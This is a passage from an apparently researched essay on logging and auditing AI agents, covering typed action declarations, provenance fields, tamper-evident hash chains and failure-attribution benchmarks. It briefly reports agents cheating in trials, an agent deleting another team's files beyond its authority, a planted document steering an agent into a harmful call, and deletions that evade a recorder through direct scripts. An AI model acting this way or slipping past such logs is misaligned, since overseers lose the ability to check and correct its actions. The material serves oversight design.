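*The Concept* explains the choice on the grounds that the tool already determines the type of act, so asking for it "would only invite lying". That is reasonable if the type means no more than "read" or "write", but an agent could use an edit tool for "setup", "revert" or "cleanup". Bobadilla and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a type on file edits would extend the check to those edits.

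This gap covers most of the editing agents do. In the KTH trials, the two models changed files with the dedicated tools 1,989 times and declared only 98 shell commands as "change-state". The journals revealed cheating through their free-text reasons, which software can't check the way it checks types.

### TRACE: recording why a claim deserves belief

EPISTEME requires a reason but doesn't test whether it is a good one. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a schema for testing reasons, called Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence. The schema has one operating rule, "no durable state change without a TRACE record". An agent system may not store a memory, approve a plan or update an obligation until there is a record with a verdict on the reasoning behind the change.

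The basic record has 33 fields, and claims about causes add 10 more. The main groups are:

- the claim and its type, such as factual, predictive, causal or practical, because a prediction needs different support from a recommendation;
- the premises, and the unstated assumptions that connect them to the claim;
- the evidence, the credibility of its sources and any objections;
- the outcome, which consists of a verdict (accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject), the checks that failed, the evidence that is missing and what would repair the claim;
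- what other programs later did on the strength of the record.

A program submits a record through a write call, and the receiving service checks it against the schema. If the record violates any constraints, the service lists them and stores nothing. Stored records are never edited. Corrections are saved as new revisions linked to the old one, so an auditor can see what the system had on record at the time.

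Programs that act on records must also reject schema versions they can't read, treat a missing or incomplete record as a reason not to act, and log what they then do. A verdict of "accept" means only that the claim has enough support. The acting program decides separately, under its own rules, whether the action is allowed.

Chang and Chang illustrate this with an invented flood rescue. A planner wants to send a boat through a short northern channel, and a forecasting model gives the plan a success score of 0.92. But the evidence also includes a score of how far the situation lies outside what the model can reliably predict, and that score is 0.82, which is over the permitted limit. The record therefore marks the claim that the channel is passable as deferred, and lists a current view of the channel as the missing evidence and a drone flight as the proposed way to get it. A separate record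 authorizes the drone flight but not the boat. The drone finds debris, a revised record marks the northern claim as rejected, and another record supports a longer southern route.

The numbers are made up. The paper reports no experiment, but it specifies one in which two identical agents work for several weeks, one saving memories only through TRACE and the other saving them freely. If the agent with TRACE doesn't make fewer errors, Chang and Chang would count that against their design.

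TRACE could have helped in the exports case, where the deletion depended on the unrecorded assumption that every recent file under a path beginning with exports/tmp belonged to the analyst. If that claim had been recorded, its evidence field would have been empty. The verdict should then have been "defer", with a listing of the matching folders as the missing evidence. That listing would have shown exports/tmp-audit before anything was lost.

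All this assumes that the agent records the right claim. An agent that hasn't thought of a second folder might record only that the user wants her exports removed, a claim for which it has strong evidence. Chang and Chang also concede that their checks test whether fields are consistent, not whether they are true, so an invented folder listing could pass.

They anticipate the objection that a model would be auditing itself, and answer that whatever the model produces goes into a field that something else can test. This is convincing for a folder listing, which the harness can compare with the file store. It is less convincing for a field such as source credibility, where the value is often another model's judgement.

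### Objects, targets and contexts in mobile networks

Mobile networks already have a standard for typed intents, TS 28.312. It comes from 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile telephony, and ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, published its version 19.5.0 in April 2026. An intent in this standard describes the result that somebody wants from the network and leaves the method to the network. It has three main parts:

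- **Objects** are the things that the intent is about, such as one subnetwork. The writer can give an identifier or a filter, for example every network slice in a certain city.
- **Targets** are desired values. Each has a name, a condition and a value, such as user throughput greater than 2 Mbps.
- **Contexts** are the circumstances in which a target applies. An operator might want fewer than 2 percent of handovers between cells to fail when the load is above 80 percent.

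The standard's "object" is thus the target in the auditing sense. Contexts have the same structure as targets, so the standard requires writers to keep the two apart. If the 80 percent load appeared among the targets, the network could treat it as a goal.

In this standard, the party that wants the result writes the intent, whereas in EPISTEME the party about to act writes the declaration. The telecom model is therefore closer to a hand-off between agents. *Intent-Based Network for RAN Management with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it this way, giving a language-model agent a structured request to raise a particular cell's energy efficiency above 800,000 bits per joule.

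In the exports case, the coordinating agent had no access to the file store, so it couldn't list the files by name. It could instead have used a filter to ask for temporary files from the past seven days owned by the analyst. Software would have matched that filter to 38 files, and the storage agent's filter, a path beginning with exports/tmp, to 61. Since a filter doesn't show which objects will match it, a log should keep both the filter and the list of objects that matched.

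*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) suggests another useful field for hand-offs. Its sample request to rebook a business trip specifies that the agent should ask if the meeting time is missing. The coordinating agent could similarly have told the storage agent to ask if more than one folder matched.

The telecom standard also has a separate form for reporting results, which gives the value achieved for each target. In ETSI's sample report on energy saving, the network meets its consumption target, with 900 against a limit of 1,000, but misses its target for average 5G download throughput, with 200 where the intent required more than 300. The sample also marks upload throughput as fulfilled at exactly 100, although the matching intent requires more than 100. This is presumably a slip, and a reader can catch it because the requirement and the result are both in fields. However, the report comes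 from the system that carried out the intent, so it is weaker evidence than a harness's observation of an agent.

### Why one missing field can defeat a log

Nian and colleagues prove a proposition that helps with choosing the fields. It concerns rules that software can check mechanically, such as a ban on deleting another team's files without approval. Applying this rule requires information on who asked for the deletion, who owned each file and whether the owner approved.

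Let F be the set of fields a rule needs, and let S be the set of steps in a run whose records could be relevant to the rule, in this case the deletion and any approval. For each step s in S, let R(s) be the set of fields an auditor can recover about s from the log. The proposition is that if S isn't empty and some field in F is missing from R(s) for every s in S, the check returns "undecidable".

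A checker can decide the rule only if each field in F appears in at least one of the relevant records, so F must be a subset of the union of all the sets R(s). The field f is in F but in none of these sets, so F is not a subset of their union and the checker can't decide the rule.

Two imaginary runs illustrate why the checker needs every field. In each, the storage agent deletes 61 files without anyone's approval. In one run the analyst's team owns all 61, and in the other the finance team owns 23 of them. If the log has no field for the owner and nothing else in it reveals ownership, the two runs leave identical logs. A checker that reads only the log must give the same answer for both, which will be wrong for one of them. Adding timings, token counts or any other entries won't help unless one of them differs between the runs.

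The proposition matters when a checker "needs" the missing field, meaning that the verdict depends on it. If the log showed that every team with files in the store had approved the deletion, a sensible checker would pass it without knowing who owned which files.

It also doesn't rule out the conversation as a source. Nian and colleagues count a field as present if the auditor can recover it from the log, and they note that an auditor can sometimes infer a field from the surviving text, for example by using writing style to identify the agent responsible. But ownership is the sort of fact that agents leave unmentioned, and here neither agent had any reason to bring up the finance team.

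A designer can use the proposition before a system goes live by writing down the rules, listing the fields each one needs and checking that the schema has them all. Nian and colleagues define a score for this as the share of rules an auditor can decide from the log. If an auditor can decide 17 of 20 rules, the score is 0.85.

The proposition does not specify who should fill in each field. The storage agent could only guess who owned the files, but the file store has that information. It makes sense for the harness to fill in everything it can look up or observe, and for the agent to supply only what exists nowhere else, which is what it believes it is doing, to which objects, and why.

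Fields also need something to check them. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested hand-offs between agents and found that structure alone did little to prevent violations. Agents broke requirements in 56.2 percent of cases with structured hand-offs, compared with 62.5 and 75.0 percent with unstructured ones in two settings. When the hand-off stated each requirement as an explicit condition, tied to a quotation, and ordinary code checked it, unsafe actions fell to 14.6 percent. The share of runs that ended in an action meeting the requirements rose by only one percentage point, so the checks mainly stopped bad actions. Under attack, violations were about 20 percentage points more common when a language model made the decision instead of code.

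### The deleted exports as a record

The two records below cover the exports case. The first needs an eighth type, "delegate", because none of EPISTEME's seven types describes a hand-off. The second uses EPISTEME's vocabulary and adds a field for the target, which EPISTEME lacks.

```
RECORD C-07
  The coordinating agent writes, before the hand-off:
    type           delegate
    target         files where owner = analyst,
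                   temporary = yes, age = 7 days or less
    reason         The user no longer needs these files.
    authority      "remove last week's temporary exports"
  The harness writes:
    requester      analyst, message M-01
    recipient      storage agent
    target list    38 files

RECORD S-12
  The storage agent writes, before the call:
    type           change-state
    target         exports/tmp/, age = 7 days or less
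    reason         The user no longer needs these files.
  The harness writes:
    parent record  C-07
    tool call      delete; path begins with exports/tmp;
                   age = 7 days or less
    target list    38 files
    effects        61 files deleted
    undeclared     23 files in exports/tmp-audit,
                   owner = finance
    finding        contradiction
```

The parent-record field lets an auditor trace the deletion to the analyst's message in two steps. Bindschaedler and colleagues' version of this link contains the requesting agent's identity, a fingerprint of the exact entry in that agent's log, and the scope of the authority the agent passed on. The target in C-07 serves as that scope. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that goes further, tying a tool call to the user's session, the agent's current plan and the permission it used. An auditor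 could then find every call that used a certain permission after the plan changed.

The authority field comes from *Intent Contracts* (2026), which includes a test condition where the agent must write a line before each command that changes anything. The line names the objects, the change and the exact words that authorise it. A harness can confirm with a simple text search that the analyst wrote the words in C-07, but it can't confirm that they cover these particular files.

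With these records, the contradiction and the 23 paths would have been in the log as soon as the deletion finished, so nobody would have had to wait for the accountant's question on Thursday. In monitor mode, the files would still have been deleted. The log would also have shown whether the storage agent listed the folders first, since the harness records every tool call, including read-only ones.

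Most of this information comes from the harness, but the storage agent's own fields help show what it intended to delete. Its declared target ends in a slash, which suggests that it meant the analyst's folder and made a mistake in writing the call. If it had declared every path beginning with exports/tmp, an investigator would conclude that it was prepared to delete from any folder that matched. The 61 deletions are the same in both cases, but a mistake in a path calls for a better deletion tool, while an agent that assumes it may delete whatever matches needs tighter limits on its authority.

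### Comparing three sets

The check that produces the finding in S-12 compares three sets. A is the set of objects that the user authorised the agent to change, D is the set that the agent declared, and C is the set that actually changed. In another invented case, the analyst names 12 old charts for deletion, so A has 12 members. The storage agent declares those charts and a template that it assumes goes with them, so D has 13. The tool deletes all 13 and also rewrites a shared index file, so C has 14.

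| Comparison | Result | When the harness can know | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| D minus A (declared but not authorised) | The template | Before the act | Over-reach |
| C minus D (changed but not declared) | The index file | After the act | Contradiction |
| C minus A (changed but not authorised) | The template and the index file | After the act | Everything changed without authority |

The over-reach is the more useful finding because the harness can still stop the call and ask the analyst about the template. The contradiction is real but may be harmless, since rewriting an index is a normal side effect of deleting files. A practical system would need a list of such side effects to avoid flagging them, or reviewers would soon stop reading the findings.

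The software has to compare members, not just totals. If the agent had declared 11 of the charts and two templates, D would still have 13 members, but the two templates would be unauthorised, and one chart that the analyst wanted removed would be missing.

A careless declaration is easier to stop than a correct one followed by a faulty call, as the exports case shows. If the storage agent declares exports/tmp/ as its target, A and D are the same 38 files, so the check before the deletion passes and the 23 undeclared files show up only afterwards. If it declares every path beginning with exports/tmp, D has 61 files, and the harness can catch the 23 extra ones before they are deleted.

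To catch the faulty call in time as well, the harness would have to work out which objects the call would change and compare them with D before running it. It could do this for a deletion by path just by listing the matching files, but it would usually have to run an arbitrary script on a copy first.

D is easy to obtain because the agent writes it. C is manageable wherever the harness can observe the system before and after the agent acts, although on a shared file store the harness has to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. A is hard to obtain because the analyst typed a short request, not a list of files, and no database records what she meant.

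The available substitutes for A have faults. Access permissions are too broad, since the storage agent evidently had permission to delete all 61 files. If the storage agent worked out A itself, any misunderstanding would enter both A and D, and the difference between them would be empty. The coordinating agent's filter in C-07 is better because it comes from a different agent, but it is still one model's interpretation of the analyst's words.

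*PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, gets A from a person. Each request carries a chain of permissions, which can begin only when a named person approves the exact terms. Every later link can narrow those terms but not widen them. Agents never hold the keys that sign the messages, because an agent with its own key could sign a false claim. If the analyst had approved a list of 38 files at the start of such a chain, the storage agent could not have obtained authority over the finance team's folder from the coordinating agent.

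This works well for the paper's example, a refund of $120 on one order, where a person can read the terms at a glance. The analyst seems less likely to check 38 file names every time she wants to tidy up, and for a request such as "get the project ready for the auditors", nobody could write the list in advance. A company might reasonably ask for approval only when a call would change objects that belong to another team. In the exports case, that would have meant one question about 23 files.

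## The case for recording acts and authority instead of motives

The harness could check everything in the storage agent's record of the deletion except the agent's reason, "The user no longer needs these files". That reason would read the same whether the agent was careful, careless or dishonest. The third position is to drop that field and log only acts and authority.

One argument for recording acts and authority is that auditors can do their job without knowing motives. None of the five conditions set by Nian and colleagues includes them. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a system for recording what agents do, also leaves them out. It argues that people should be able to know what happened, prove it to third parties and check that the actions stayed within authorised bounds. The exports case can be settled on those terms, because the storage agent deleted 23 of the finance team's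 files without the team's approval, which breaks the rule whatever the agent's motive.

Storing an agent's reasons is also risky. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, personal data it retrieved and details of its access credentials, which makes the log worth attacking. Leaving out the reasoning removes only part of this risk, because tool-call arguments can also contain personal data.

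*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the opposite view and advises developers to log reasoning traces, including how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Some of this disagreement is about what the log is for. An engineer who wants to stop the storage agent from repeating the deletion needs to know why the agent chose it, but someone deciding whether the deletion was allowed doesn't need that information.

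The third position is harder to apply to rules that mention a purpose, such as a rule that staff may open a customer's file only to handle a complaint. Its best answer is to record the purpose as part of the authority. *Authorization Architectures* does this with a field called "invocation intent", which holds the task or instruction that connects an action to something a human approved. In the exports case, the field would hold the analyst's request, and an auditor could confirm that she made it. The auditor would still have to judge whether the deletion served that request.

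### Eight fields and no reason

Agent Flight Recorder, the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight fields:

| Field | What it holds | In the exports case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Delete recent files whose path begins with exports/tmp |
| Policy evaluation | Which automatic checks ran, their verdicts and the version of the policy | Allowed |
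| Human approval | Who approved, what they were shown and when | None |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The same deletion |
| Effects | What changed, or the error | 61 files deleted |
| Context provenance | The documents and earlier tool results behind the action, and whether the system was live or a test | A listing of the folders, if the agent made one |
| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent, tool and skill versions in use | The storage agent's version |
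| Delegation provenance | The requesting agent, the matching entry in its log and the authority it passed on | The coordinating agent's hand-off |

The intent field is useful because a reader can compare later fields with it without knowing what the agent was trying to achieve. If the intent and the execution don't match, something between the model and the tool altered the call. If the effects are wider than the command suggests, the command did more than expected.

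The context field provides some of the evidence that an investigator would otherwise look for in the agent's reasoning. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent retrieves a document containing a malicious instruction and makes a harmful call several steps later. An investigator can trace the call to the document if each event lists what the agent had consumed. For the deleted exports, a listing that included exports/tmp-audit would prove that the agent had the information, even if its reasoning never mentioned the folder, but not that the agent took notice of it.

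The schema does lose the agent's stated target, which a typed declaration would keep. In the previous section's record, the storage agent declared exports/tmp/ as its target and then wrote a broader call, which suggested a mistake. Agent Flight Recorder would keep only the broader call, so the mistake would look the same as a decision to delete everything the call matched.

The fingerprint that links the deletion to the coordinating agent's entry for the hand-off is a hash, a short value computed from the entry's content. In practice, any change to the content produces a different hash. An auditor who obtains the entry can recompute its hash. If it matches the recorded one, this is the entry that the deletion refers to, and nobody has changed it since. When the agents belong to different companies, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend adding a signed token that states the scope of the authority,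 so that the auditor can confirm that the first company granted it.

The researchers planted failures in simulated logs and compared two ways of finding them. To find the check on a destructive command, they ran a keyword search of a plain log, which returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A query on the policy field returned only the correct one. When they asked whether one agent had delegated the action to another, the keyword search returned all 13 delegation events in the log, while the structured query followed the link to the right one. But the researchers wrote the queries themselves, and they concede that a plain log is a weaker baseline than a mature audit product. A language model reading the same log would probably also have done better than a keyword search.

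### Why intent has no "after"

Bhatia and Neuman go further, arguing that a system can confirm after an action that it followed the rules but can only estimate whether the action was what the user wanted, so even a perfect log wouldn't verify intent. The user's feedback doesn't verify it either, because the outcome influences the feedback. An analyst pleased with her tidy folder might approve of a deletion she would never have requested.

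Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem, discussed in the case for typed declarations. Bhatia and Neuman don't rely on the theorem, which concerns well-defined properties of programs that no general method can check. In their view, intent has no formal definition, so even a perfect checker would have nothing definite to check against.

Bhatia and Neuman still want systems to consider intent, but separately from whether an action follows the rules. A system would give a pass or fail on the rules and an openly uncertain estimate of how well the action fits the user's wishes. To the objection that a score nobody can validate merely relabels the problem, they reply that it at least shows the user the uncertainty. This reply is only partly convincing. A score of 0.9 suggests that about nine in ten such actions turn out to be what people wanted, but Bhatia and Neuman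 say that nobody can calibrate the score in this way, and they list this among the problems they can't solve.

A system still needs a minimum score for acting without confirmation. This threshold would depend mainly on how hard the action is to undo, so a permanent deletion would need a higher score than a move to an archive. If the threshold is too high, the system will request confirmation so often that users start approving requests without reading them.

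Bhatia and Neuman's argument about hand-offs matters most for multi-agent logs. If the storage agent belonged to another company, the coordinating agent could send it a score for how well the deletion matched the analyst's wishes, but without the conversation that produced the score. The other company could trust the score blindly, try to recalculate it without the evidence, or ask for the conversation and receive the first company's internal messages. They conclude that a bare score is worse than nothing if the recipient trusts it. Permissions are better suited to hand-offs because the recipient can check their scope for itself.

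These points are about the user's intent. An agent's reasons may be easier to determine, because researchers can rerun an agent with one piece of evidence changed and see whether it still acts the same way, which they can't do with the analyst. Uncertainty also doesn't mean that a log should record nothing. Courts infer what people intended from what they did, without a formal definition of intent.

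The main example in the same paper also shows a risk of logging only compliance. A user's assistant pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification, which goes beyond what the user permitted, so a security monitor stops the process. The log would show a correct refusal, but the user has lost both the deposit and the flat, and nobody asked whether they would rather have handed over the documents.

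### What Verifiable Intent verifies

Bhatia and Neuman's example of a misleading name is Verifiable Intent, the standard that Mastercard developed with Google. At the launch, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), asked in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* how anyone can know that an agent is doing exactly what its user asked and nothing more, and presented the standard as part of the answer. The technical description, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), makes the narrower claim that the standard offers cryptographic evidence that an agent's actions were "within the scope delegated by a human user".

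The evidence consists of digital signatures. A signer computes a signature from a message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. In the description, the sample request "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse" leads to three layers of signed records.

1. A credential provider, such as a bank, signs a record that ties the user's identity to a key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
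2. The user's device signs the limits, here $300 and the shop, and names the key that the agent will use. This lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent chooses the goods and signs two records that last about five minutes, one with the payment for the card network and one with the basket for the shop. Each carries the same fingerprint of the basket, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket.

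If the user is present and confirms the final basket, the agent only forwards the approval and the third layer isn't needed.

Software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant at the time of the purchase. The product's name, brand, colour and size are only "informational context". If the user wanted a junior racket and the agent bought an adult one for $280, the purchase could pass all three checks. So the standard's own description supports Bhatia and Neuman's complaint about the name, and "verifiable authorisation" would be more accurate.

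According to a draft posted with the IETF, which develops internet standards, the limits cover the transaction but not the circumstances around it, such as whether a venue is open. The draft proposes a new family of constraints for these. EMVCo, which maintains technical specifications for card payments, is concerned with lasting permissions. A signature on a monthly limit of $300 doesn't show how much the agent has already spent, so three purchases of $150 could each look acceptable. EMVCo's draft framework would let shops, banks and others register and look up what the consumer authorised, including cumulative budgets.

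*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Agent Payments Protocol, a related system from Google that also uses signed permissions. The paper concludes that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if, before anyone signed, someone manipulated the information that shaped the purchase.

The record is still useful for an audit. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that is taking on both payment systems, says fraud investigators and regulators need to know what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Verifiable Intent is designed to provide this information, and it has started to do so outside the laboratory. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live transaction in which an agent bought a cup of coffee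 and the system recorded what the consumer had authorised.

### An older dispute about what messages mean

Researchers argued over the same problem in the 1990s, when agents were hand-written programs. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came from a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to help such programs share knowledge. Each message carried a label, called a performative, that gave its purpose. An agent could send "raining" under the label "tell", for example, and other labels covered queries and subscriptions. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which started in 1996 with members such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, proposed a rival language, FIPA-ACL, whose definitions came largely from France Télécom's language Arcol.

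These labels were typed declarations of a sort, and their designers had to define them. KQML originally assumed that each agent had a store of knowledge, which "tell" reported on, and later work gave it a more formal definition. Arcol defined its labels by the sender's state of mind. An agent could "inform" another that it was raining only if three things were true:

- the sender believed that it was raining;
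- the receiver did not already believe it, as far as the sender could establish;
- the sender intended the receiver to come to believe it.

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in 1998 that nobody outside the sender could check its beliefs. He argued that when two agents fail to understand each other, somebody has to be able to determine which one broke the standard. If the standard refers to beliefs, that requires finding out what an agent believes. But most programs contain nothing labelled as a belief, and two programs with identical lists of beliefs can behave differently because the rest of their code differs. Singh wrote that, in practice, an agent would comply if its designer said it did, and a comment in the code declaring the program correct would be as good as a test.

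He also thought the definitions ruled out ordinary communication. A seller who ends a negotiation with "Okay, so the price is $5" is telling the buyer something the buyer already believes, which Arcol forbade. And agents that bargain can't assume everyone is sincere.

Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A seller who quotes a price commits to honouring it if the buyer replies within a set period. A buyer who accepts commits to a payment that won't bounce. An observer can check both commitments from the messages and the payment, without seeing either agent's code. The commitments bind the agents regardless of what they meant. Singh compared this to an auction, where a bidder owes the price even if the bid was a mistake.

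Singh accepted that beliefs and intentions are a natural way to design an agent. He advised designers to use them for their own agents but not to expect to know those of other people's agents. He also conceded that a purely behavioural approach might be unable to describe complex agents. He was working on a compromise in which a statement is satisfied if the world matches it, and a request is satisfied if the receiver acts on it with the necessary intention and know-how. The condition for requests still depends on the receiver's state of mind, so the compromise didn't fully avoid his own objection.

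In *Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) treated conformance as a problem common to both languages. Finin had led the work on KQML. They also counted practical services such as naming, registration and authentication among these problems, and thought the answers to such questions could make a language succeed or fail, whether or not they belonged in its specification.

Neither language became the common standard its designers wanted. KQML split into dialects, so agents from different projects couldn't communicate, and FIPA-ACL superseded it. Several agent platforms adopted FIPA's standard, but it never got the commercial support its backers expected. FIPA, a Swiss organisation, dissolved in 2005, and an IEEE committee took over its work. Singh's objection may have contributed to these failures, but incompatible dialects and weak demand would explain much of them on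 their own. His alternative didn't become the standard either. How to formalize meaning was still a central concern in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013), which he wrote with eight other researchers.

Agents built on language models mostly use ordinary language, and Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that this brings back the ambiguity that the formal languages were meant to reduce. Singh's distinction also applies to the newer schemas. An agent that declares "collect-info" in EPISTEME commits to changing no files, which the harness can check. The reason recorded with that declaration is closer to one of Arcol's beliefs. Singh's argument therefore counts against the reason field but not the type and target fields, so someone could accept all of it and still want agents to declare what they are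 about to do.

### Intent as a volume of airspace

Drone traffic management already uses declarations of this kind. Before a flight, the operator files an "operational intent" describing where the drone will be and when. DroneTalks' *What is an operational intent, and how are they constructed?* introduces it as a set of four-dimensional volumes of space and time. *ASTM F3548-21* (2021), ASTM International's technical standard for companies that provide drone traffic services, bases two checks on these volumes.

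The first check takes place before take-off. Two planned flights with volumes V₁ and V₂ conflict when V₁ ∩ V₂ is not empty, meaning that both volumes include the same point in space at the same moment. The second check compares actual flights with their declarations. A drone conforms as long as its position and the time, (x, y, z, t), lie inside its declared volume. If an operator declares a corridor between 60 and 90 metres high from 14:05 to 14:12, a drone at 95 metres at 14:09 has left its volume, and so has one that is still in the corridor at 14:13.

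Neither check involves the purpose of the flight. The drone could be carrying medicine or filming a wedding, and the operator could be lying about which, without affecting the result. Here, "intent" means a promise about behaviour. According to ASTM International's *New Standard Will Help Satisfy Traffic Management Requirements for Drones*, the standard also covers how well operations conform in aggregate, and how others stay aware of the situation when a flight stops conforming.

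An operator could always keep the promise by declaring an enormous volume. But a larger volume is more likely to overlap with someone else's, so the first check discourages broad declarations. Nothing similar discourages them in a file system. A storage agent could declare the whole file store as its target and never contradict its declaration, unless broad declarations had a deterrent, such as requiring human approval.

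The problem is also easier for drones because everyone in aviation can use the same coordinates, and a point is either inside a volume of airspace or outside it. File paths work similarly, but a request to get a project ready for the auditors has no equivalent of coordinates. The rules for drones are also still developing. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on December 3 that the final US regulations for flights beyond the operator's line of sight were still under federal review.

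### Why an unaltered log can be incomplete

A log of acts and authority is evidence only if nobody has secretly rewritten it. The basic protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody edits entry 12, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 13. But a person who controls the whole file can recompute every later hash as well. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article on an open-source logging package for agents, gives the example of a company that deletes the records of an embarrassing Tuesday and reseals the chain, which is then perfectly consistent.

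The remedy is a witness outside the company's control, since outsiders would have little reason to trust one the company ran itself. The witness periodically stores the number of records and the hash of the latest one. If it noted 460 records on Tuesday night, a rebuilt chain with only 400 up to that point will reveal the deletion.

Agent Flight Recorder adds another layer between the chain and the outside world. It groups entries, usually a hundred at a time, and combines their hashes in a Merkle tree: it hashes them in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and continues until a single root remains. This makes it cheap to prove that one entry belongs to a large log. As *PCM* explains, the proof needs only ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes for a tree with n entries, so 20 are enough for a million. The recorder then combines each root with the previous one:

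R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

Here M_t is the root of the current group, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. A missing group breaks the sequence. The recorder publishes each R_t on a public blockchain, which acts as the witness.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and recorded how often each version of the system noticed:

| Tampering | Structured fields only | With hash chain | With Merkle tree | With published roots |
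|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions for different readers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry held its hash. Two conflicting versions of a log can also each be internally consistent, so only an outside record can reveal the conflict. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, and the researchers estimated that publishing to a cheap blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. They don't think everyone needs a blockchain. Storage that can't be overwritten is enough for a company's internal audits, and a trusted log or timestamping service may be simpler for two companies that can agree on one in advance.

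The design also helps with privacy. The recorder can encrypt each event with a separate key, so a company can show an auditor three events out of a thousand and keep the rest encrypted. The auditor can confirm that the three are genuine. This limit on disclosure holds only while the company cooperates, since a court that obtained the key for a whole group of events could read all of them.

A signature identifies the signer, but it doesn't show that the message is true or that the signer had permission to send it. If the coordinating agent's hand-off carries a valid signature, an auditor knows which key holder asked for the deletion. The auditor still needs the record of authority to determine whether that party had any right to ask.

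All of these methods protect only entries that exist. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. If the storage agent deleted files through a script that contacted the file store directly, the recorder would not record the deletion, and the chain would still verify. The recorder also misses anything that agents communicate outside their tool calls. An attacker who controls the machine can also write false entries, which the hashes and the witness would then preserve unchanged.

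Brian Kuan, who wrote the package that Help Net Security describes, cites the July attack on Hugging Face as a practical example of this gap. An agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days, and according to Kuan, Hugging Face reported that only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that special hardware could prove that the recording software ran unmodified, which would make it harder to bypass, but they leave this to future work. A simpler test is to compare the log with a record kept by a different system. If the file store recorded 61 deletions and the agents' logs show only 38, 23 are missing from the logs, even if all the hashes match.

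## How much an auditor can recover from free text

Language models did well at checking Meyer and colleagues' phone calls when told what to look for, but an investigator often knows only that a multi-agent run failed. The investigator then has to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step from the log, a task researchers call failure attribution. The logs in their tests consist mostly of text that agents wrote, so the scores give a rough idea of how much an auditor can recover from a conversation.

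### The decisive step

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Let T≤t be a run up to step t, let T′ be any way it could continue from there, and let Ω be 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : Ω(T≤t ⊕ T′) = 0 for every possible T′ }

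where ⊕ joins the two parts of the run. The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

In the exports case, the delete call is the decisive step if nobody can restore the files. The coordinating agent's loosely worded hand-off isn't decisive, because the storage agent could still have listed the folders and noticed the second one. If a third agent had to review every deletion before it ran, and it approved this one, its approval would be the decisive step, because the reviewer had the last chance to prevent the loss.

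The definition refers to what would have happened, which a log doesn't contain. Most benchmarks therefore rely on people to judge where the decisive step lies, and score a method by how often its answer matches theirs. The error may also surface long after it occurs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), another benchmark, tests whether a reader can use a log to tell an error's origin from its later symptoms. In the exports case, the first symptom anyone noticed was the accountant's question on Thursday.

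*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent and step that caused a failure. It has 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from a hand-designed system. The paper tested giving a language model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* uses these figures to argue that people should keep control of verdicts, and adds that a later method reached 36.2 percent on steps.

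### Scores in 2026

*When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) each compared many newer methods. The table gives the best score on each test in their comparisons, with the 2025 result at the top.

| Test | Failed runs in the benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
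| Who&When, 2026 | 184 | 69.6% | 46.7% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | 70.8% | 38.4% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 54.2% | 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | 69.4% | 72.4% |

The two scores in a row don't always come from the same method. On TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the best results for agents and for steps came from differently trained versions of one small 9-billion-parameter model. Neither comparison included the leading companies' most capable models, so higher scores may be possible.

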